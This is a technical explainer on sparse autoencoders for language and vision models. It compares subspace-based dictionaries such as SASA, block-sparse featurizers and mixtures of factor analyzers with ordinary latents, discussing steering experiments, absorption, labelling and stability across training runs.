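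To steer, they set one component's latents to zero and amplified another's. Replacing China's component with Nigeria's made the model answer a question about China's capital with "Abuja". They repeated the experiment for the country questions using only the latent with the largest effect on the output:

| What they changed | Success with whole components | Success with one latent each |
|---|---|---|
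| The country | 96% | 83% |
| The relation | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

The components did better, but one latent was enough in most cases. The advantage may have little to do with combined meaning. A component can contain latents for the same country at many successive layers, so setting one to zero leaves the others active. Amplifying a whole component also adds more to the model's activations than amplifying one latent. Components were less reliable outside the country questions, with success rates of 64 to 98 percent for translation and 19 to 48 percent for changing verbs.

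These results support steering with groups, but they provide little evidence about small clusters in a single layer. Deng and colleagues linked latents only between layers. They also raised all the latents of a component together, in proportion to each one's maximum, so they did not vary the balance within a component.

Varying the balance would be easy in a cluster such as "some of" and "all of". Suppose the two decoder directions are 60 degrees apart. Changing the strengths from (3, 1) to (1, 3) changes the direction of the contribution but keeps its length at 3.61, so any effect on the output would come from the balance rather than from a longer contribution. If the blend represents a quantity, the intermediate steps should make the model continue as it does after "most of" or "many of". If the output stays close to one quantity and then jumps to the other, the cluster would resemble the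 weekdays, with nothing meaningful between the two states.

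## Dictionaries that use subspaces in place of single latents

Researchers formed the clusters described so far after training, by grouping latents that each have a single direction. If a cluster's span is the right unit, a dictionary could learn subspaces during training instead. Several teams built such dictionaries in 2026, two for language models and one for vision models.

### How SASA works

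Dalili and Mahdavi call their design a subspace-aware sparse autoencoder, or SASA. It has K groups of r directions each in place of separate latents, and it processes an activation vector x in four steps:

1. The encoder computes r numbers for each group, pₖ = Eₖx. There is no ReLU, so the numbers can be negative.
2. A gate measures the length of each group's list of numbers, ‖pₖ‖.
3. The gate keeps the s longest groups unchanged and sets all the others to zero.
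4. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its direction and adds up the results.

Suppose three groups of two directions give the coordinates (3, −1), (2, 2) and (2.5, 0). Their lengths are 3.16, 2.83 and 2.5, so selecting groups by length with s = 2 keeps all four coordinates of the first two groups. An ordinary TopK autoencoder that kept the four largest values would choose 3, 2.5, 2 and 2, and would drop the first group's second coordinate, −1.

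Training makes this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖D₁E₁‖∗ + ‖D₂E₂‖∗ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. No sparsity penalty applies inside a group, which removes the reward an L1 autoencoder gets for adding redundant directions within a feature's span. The second term controls how many dimensions each group uses. The matrix DₖEₖ turns an activation vector into the group's contribution. Its nuclear norm, ‖·‖∗, is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly the group passes on each of its main directions. If a group has six directions and its feature needs only two, the penalty pushes the four surplus singular values towards zero.

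The penalty also discourages splitting a feature across groups. Suppose a feature's values form a circle. A single group that reproduces the plane exactly has two singular values of 1, so its penalty is 2λ. If two groups each handled half of the circle, each would still need both dimensions, and their total penalty would be 4λ for the same reconstruction. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution sends almost every value to a single group. Their proof assumes one feature spread evenly over a sphere, a wide enough group and a small enough λ, so it does not cover real activations, which contain many features at once.

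In practice, the groups only partly adapt the number of dimensions they use to the number a feature needs. In a test on artificial data, groups of ten directions represented features with one to eight dimensions. The penalty reduced the number of dimensions the groups effectively used from 7.1 to 4.2 for one-dimensional features, and from 8.1 to 7.9 for eight-dimensional ones. A SASA group that uses four dimensions may therefore represent a feature that needs only one.

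### A matched comparison on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small with 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active on each token. They compared it with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders that had the same number of directions (24,576), about 120 active latents per token and the same 300 million training tokens. They normalised the inputs and warmed up the learning rate only for SASA, so the training setups did not fully match.

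| Measure | Better score | SASA | Best ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the member of a concept family | Higher | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Absorption, concept families | Lower | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Absorption, first letters | Lower | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Cross-entropy score | Higher | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Predicting activity from a label | Higher | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The first row uses ten families, such as weekdays, colours and animals. For each family, Dalili and Mahdavi picked the single group that best detected it, or up to six ordinary latents. They then trained a classifier to identify the member present, such as a particular weekday, from the activation strengths. The result suggests that a group can represent both the family and the member.

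However, the rules for choosing latents put the ordinary autoencoders at a disadvantage. A latent qualified only if it fired on at least half of the family's examples. This rule would exclude a latent for Monday alone, which fires on about a seventh of weekday examples. It would also exclude the latents for the other six days, even though all seven together, like the spokes of the weekday cluster in GPT-2 Small, would identify the day almost perfectly.

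This rule seems to have made a difference. In sparser dictionaries with half as many directions, raising the limit from six latents to 24 left all three ordinary autoencoders at the same scores, between 48 and 53 percent, presumably because no more latents qualified. In the main comparison, a limit of 24 directions reduced SASA's lead from 17 points to eight. The test shows that one group can do a job that ordinary autoencoders divide among many latents, but not that the ordinary latents contain less information about the member.

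The absorption scores also need care, because the family test treats a whole group as one unit and so compares six directions with one. The first-letter test is fairer because it scores SASA's numbers individually, but SASA's advantage there depends on sparsity. With 60 active numbers per token instead of 120, BatchTopK scored 9.1 percent and SASA 10.7 percent.

Group width also matters. With two directions per group, family absorption rose to 43.4 percent, close to that of the best ordinary autoencoder, so groups the size of the "some of" and "all of" pair gave very little improvement on this measure.

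The cross-entropy score measures how well the language model predicts text when a dictionary's reconstructions replace the model's activations. A score of 100 percent means the replacement does no harm, and zero means it is no better than deleting the activations. SASA lost 1.3 points and BatchTopK lost 0.3, so grouping clearly reduced accuracy.

### Steering with month and weekday groups

To test whether groups affect a model's output, Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, with eight directions per group. They picked the group that best detected month names and the one that best detected weekday names. Each prompt repeated a sentence but stopped before the name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They then removed everything in the group's subspace from the activation on the first "Monday" and measured the total probability of a weekday name coming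 next.

| Change to the activation | Any month name | Any weekday name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Remove the selected group's subspace | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Remove the second-best group for the same concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Remove the other concept's group | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Remove a random eight-dimensional subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Subtract a random vector of the same length | 86.2% | 89.7% |

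They also tested the reverse by replacing the first month or weekday name with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp", and adding twice the group's average contribution on month names or on weekday names. The probability of a month name rose from 5.6 to 78.7 percent, and that of a weekday name from 5.0 to 80.1 percent. At this strength, vectors of the same length from the control groups or in random directions never raised either probability above 12 percent. In sentences about weekdays, the month vector still raised the probability of a month name from 0.6 to 56.8 percent.

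Given the controls, these effects are unlikely to come from the size of the change or from calendar words in general. The experiment shows that the group as a whole represents months, but it added only a single direction, averaged over names, and measured the probability of any month rather than a particular one. It therefore does not test whether moving within the group changes January to June. The experiment also did not compare the group with ordinary latents, so a single "month" latent might have worked as well.

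### Blocks of directions in vision models

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, use the same basic unit, which they call a block, in three designs called block-sparse featurizers. One closely resembles SASA without the nuclear-norm penalty. Another forces the directions within a block to be perpendicular. The third shrinks each block by a fixed length θ:

new block = max(1 − θ/‖z‖, 0) × z

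A block with strengths z = (3, 4) has length 5. With θ = 1, the block shrinks by a fifth to (2.4, 3.2), which keeps the ratio between the two strengths. An L1 penalty that subtracted 1 from each strength would give (2, 3) and change the ratio.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel and colleagues first tested the designs on artificial data made by adding up points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. A single block reproduced 93 to 97 percent of a shape's variance. An ordinary TopK autoencoder reproduced about 53 percent, even though it could use its best few directions against a single block of the same size. The data matched the blocks' assumptions exactly, so this result shows only that the method works if those assumptions are true.

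Nobody knows the true shapes in DINOv3, a vision model, so Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each dictionary needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Much of the saving from using blocks comes from needing fewer bits to list which units are active. Picking 32 latents out of 8,192 takes about 298 bits, while picking eight blocks of four latents out of 2,048 blocks takes about 73. Descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions.

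This calculation counts the bits an ordinary autoencoder needs as if every set of latents were equally likely to fire. When latents fire in clusters, some sets are far more common than others, and a code that gave those sets shorter descriptions would need fewer bits on average. Part of the blocks' advantage may therefore come from how the calculation encodes ordinary latents.

Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average, as measured by stable rank. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, so it can be low even when many directions matter. For example, one block in the paper, from an older vision model, InceptionV1, represents the orientation of curves using three main patterns, which account for 59, 18 and 12 percent of its variance. Each pattern fills a plane, so the three need six directions. If each pattern splits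 its variance evenly between two directions, the block's stable rank is only about 3.4.

The same block covers the full circle of orientations, whereas individual neurons and ordinary latents each respond to a narrow range. The second of the three patterns repeats every half turn, which explains why some curve-detecting neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees.

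Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks will fit language less well than images, because the structure of language may be hierarchical or unfold over time. SASA's results on GPT-2 suggest that blocks can work for some words, but most of its examples are calendar terms and place names, which are among the words most likely to have a simple geometry.

### Regions with a local subspace

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a different unit. They divide the activation space into regions, each with a centre μ and ten directions of its own. The model, a mixture of factor analyzers, describes an activation in region k as

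x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where Wₖ contains the region's directions and z gives the position relative to its centre. They trained mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2b. Some regions covered a broad theme, such as film genres, while others covered a single word, such as "National", with directions that separated its uses in sport from those in government.

A region represents the whole activation, whereas a block represents one of several parts that are summed. The difference matters when two unrelated topics appear together. Suppose football contributes (4, 0) to an activation and recipes contribute (0, 3). A recipe that mentions football gives (4, 3), which a block dictionary represents by adding the two contributions. A mixture can only average its regions, with weights that sum to one, and every average of (4, 0) and (0, 3) lies on the line between them, so the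 mixture would need a separate region for football recipes. On Fel and colleagues' artificial data, where shapes are added together, the mixture reproduced only 38 percent of a shape's variance. Adding its subspaces instead of averaging them raised this to 88 percent.

Concepts are also split across regions, as they are across ordinary latents. When Shafran and colleagues asked a language model to compare each region with its three nearest neighbours, 61 percent of regions shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20 percent with all three. Several regions, for instance, covered emotions. Someone studying a broad concept would still have to group the related regions.

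Shafran and colleagues tested how readable the regions are by splitting 50 activations into parts and measuring how much of the parts' total length belonged to parts that made sense in context. The share was 96 percent for regions and 29 percent for ordinary autoencoders. But a region gives only two parts, a centre and an offset, and the centre may be long because it includes whatever is common to most activations. The criteria also differed. An ordinary latent passed if its existing label fitted the context, while an offset passed if nearby examples in the region had something in common that distant ones lacked.

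An intervention experiment is better evidence that position within a region matters. Shafran and colleagues could still isolate the information that Gemma-2-2b uses to place a city in a country or continent when they used only the centres. But on a multiple-choice task, where the model must track which option is correct, dropping the local directions reduced accuracy from 80 to 39 percent. Their steering beat ordinary latents in most settings, but it used only the centres, so it isn't evidence for the subspaces.

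### What a list of latents leaves out

Apollo Research's post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* makes a more general argument for larger units. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructed every activation perfectly and every latent had a perfect label. Someone given only the labels could build a copy of the activation space by assigning each latent a random direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. The same latents would fire on the same texts, but the directions for the weekdays would no longer be arranged in calendar order. Giving that person the original decoder directions would restore the order but not explain it.

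The argument establishes that the labels are incomplete, but not that the model uses the missing order, because a ring of weekdays can also arise from words appearing near each other in text. A dictionary of subspaces would resolve only part of the objection. It would keep the weekdays together in one unit, but someone would still have to describe their arrangement inside it, and the positions of thousands of groups relative to each other would remain unexplained.

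SASA's groups have some structure of this kind. In a smaller GPT-2 dictionary, Dalili and Mahdavi took the 500 most active groups and, for each pair of groups, found the two most similar directions, one from each group. The median cosine similarity was 0.131, about what randomly placed five-dimensional subspaces would give. But 0.16 percent of the pairs, or about 200, were above 0.5, which is very unlikely by chance. Those groups may share a feature or represent related ones.

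### Whether units recur between training runs

Autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point learn partly different latents, as Peng, Kleinberg and Garg note in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). This may be because the runs learn the same subspaces but represent them with different directions. For example, two directions at 0 and 90 degrees span the same plane as two at 45 and 135 degrees, but no direction in the first pair has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with one in the second. Comparing latents one by one would therefore suggest that the two runs had learned different things, even though they had learned the same plane.

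This can explain only some of the differences. Training an ordinary autoencoder favors certain directions, because latent strengths cannot be negative and the loss penalizes each active latent. If most of a feature's values lie near two axes, both runs should find those axes. The choice of axes is nearly arbitrary only when the values spread evenly around the plane. Comparing the subspaces of SASA dictionaries trained from different starting points would test this directly. The GPT-2 scores are averages over three runs that scored similarly on most measures, but runs with different groups could still score similarly.

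Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also found that single latents are more stable than the usual account suggests. They trained autoencoders of many widths on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. About 70 percent of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. They also proved that if activations are sums of a few features from a fixed list, and those features occur in every combination, a dictionary smaller than that list can describe the activations exactly only by sometimes using at least twice as many features.

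Their proof probably doesn't apply to a feature that fills a plane. Any two axes that describe the plane are nearly always active together, so the required combinations never occur. Both positions could be right if single latents are stable for features with one direction and unstable for those with several. The 30 percent without a match in every larger dictionary would be a good place to look for features with several directions.

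### Labels and coordinates inside a group

Groups are harder to label than single latents. In the GPT-2 comparison, automatic labels predicted a unit's activity with 83.2 percent accuracy for SASA and 86.3 to 88.4 percent for the ordinary autoencoders. This test uses only the length of a group's contribution, so a label can score well without describing positions inside the group.

Group 1473 in the GPT-2 dictionary responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different areas of its subspace. But its five strongest examples are all weekdays, so a label based on them would probably be too narrow, as happened with the hub of the weekday cluster.

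Averages over all units may also hide where labels fail. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that the latents with the largest share of total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. The GPT-2 labelling test counts every sampled unit equally, so it doesn't show whether groups or latents have better labels among the units that contribute most.

Zhang and Wang propose that a good dictionary should have one unit per concept and one concept per unit. Twelve latents that divide a ring of months break the first rule if "month" is a single concept, because all twelve represent it. Group 1473 breaks the second rule if "Monday" and "1997" are separate concepts, because it contains both. The choice between latents and groups therefore depends partly on how finely one wants to divide meanings, which neither rule specifies.

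The numbers inside a block are largely arbitrary and so hard to interpret, which makes having one label for the whole block more of a problem. Rotating a block's directions and its numbers together changes neither the length of the vector of numbers nor the reconstruction. The same position can be (3, 4) in one set of axes and (5, 0) in another, and training does little to favor either. Fel and colleagues get around this by applying principal component analysis to each block's contributions, which gives a standard set of axes. However, these axes depend on the mix of text, and the method can't single out any axes on an evenly filled circle, where the variance is the same in every direction.

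A cluster of ordinary latents is easier to interpret in this respect. The "some of" and "all of" latents each have examples and a label, so we can interpret blends of the two by comparing them with these known points. A block containing the same plane would have no such points until someone found them. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that learning a subspace doesn't produce interpretable coordinates, and that they often had to inspect groups by hand.

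### When the active set changes

Any larger unit also needs to stay active when the wording changes slightly. Ordinary latents often do not. For example, adding "yellow" to "shovel" switches off many of the noun's latents. Bolik and colleagues investigated why, and interference between overlapping directions seemed too weak to explain the losses. Absorption did not seem to be the main cause either, because Matryoshka autoencoders, which should reduce it, showed the same trend.

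They also tested whether the set of active latents reflects human concepts. Words with overlapping sets tended to belong to the same category, but the sets generally recovered human categories slightly less well than the full activation vectors did. Within a category, overlap was almost unrelated to how typical of the category people judged each word to be, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. The set of active latents is therefore a poor summary of a word's meaning, perhaps partly because it leaves out how strongly each latent is active.

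Groups might be more stable than single latents when an adjective is added. If the adjective changes a group's values from (3, 1) to (1, 3), their vector keeps the same length, so the group remains active. With two separate latents and a threshold of 1.5, one would turn off and the other would turn on. But fixing the number of active groups has the same drawback as TopK. If 20 groups are active on "shovel" and "yellow" activates one more, another has to drop out, however well it still fits. Repeating the adjective test on SASA would show whether the groups for "shovel" stay active and whether the position inside each group stays the same.
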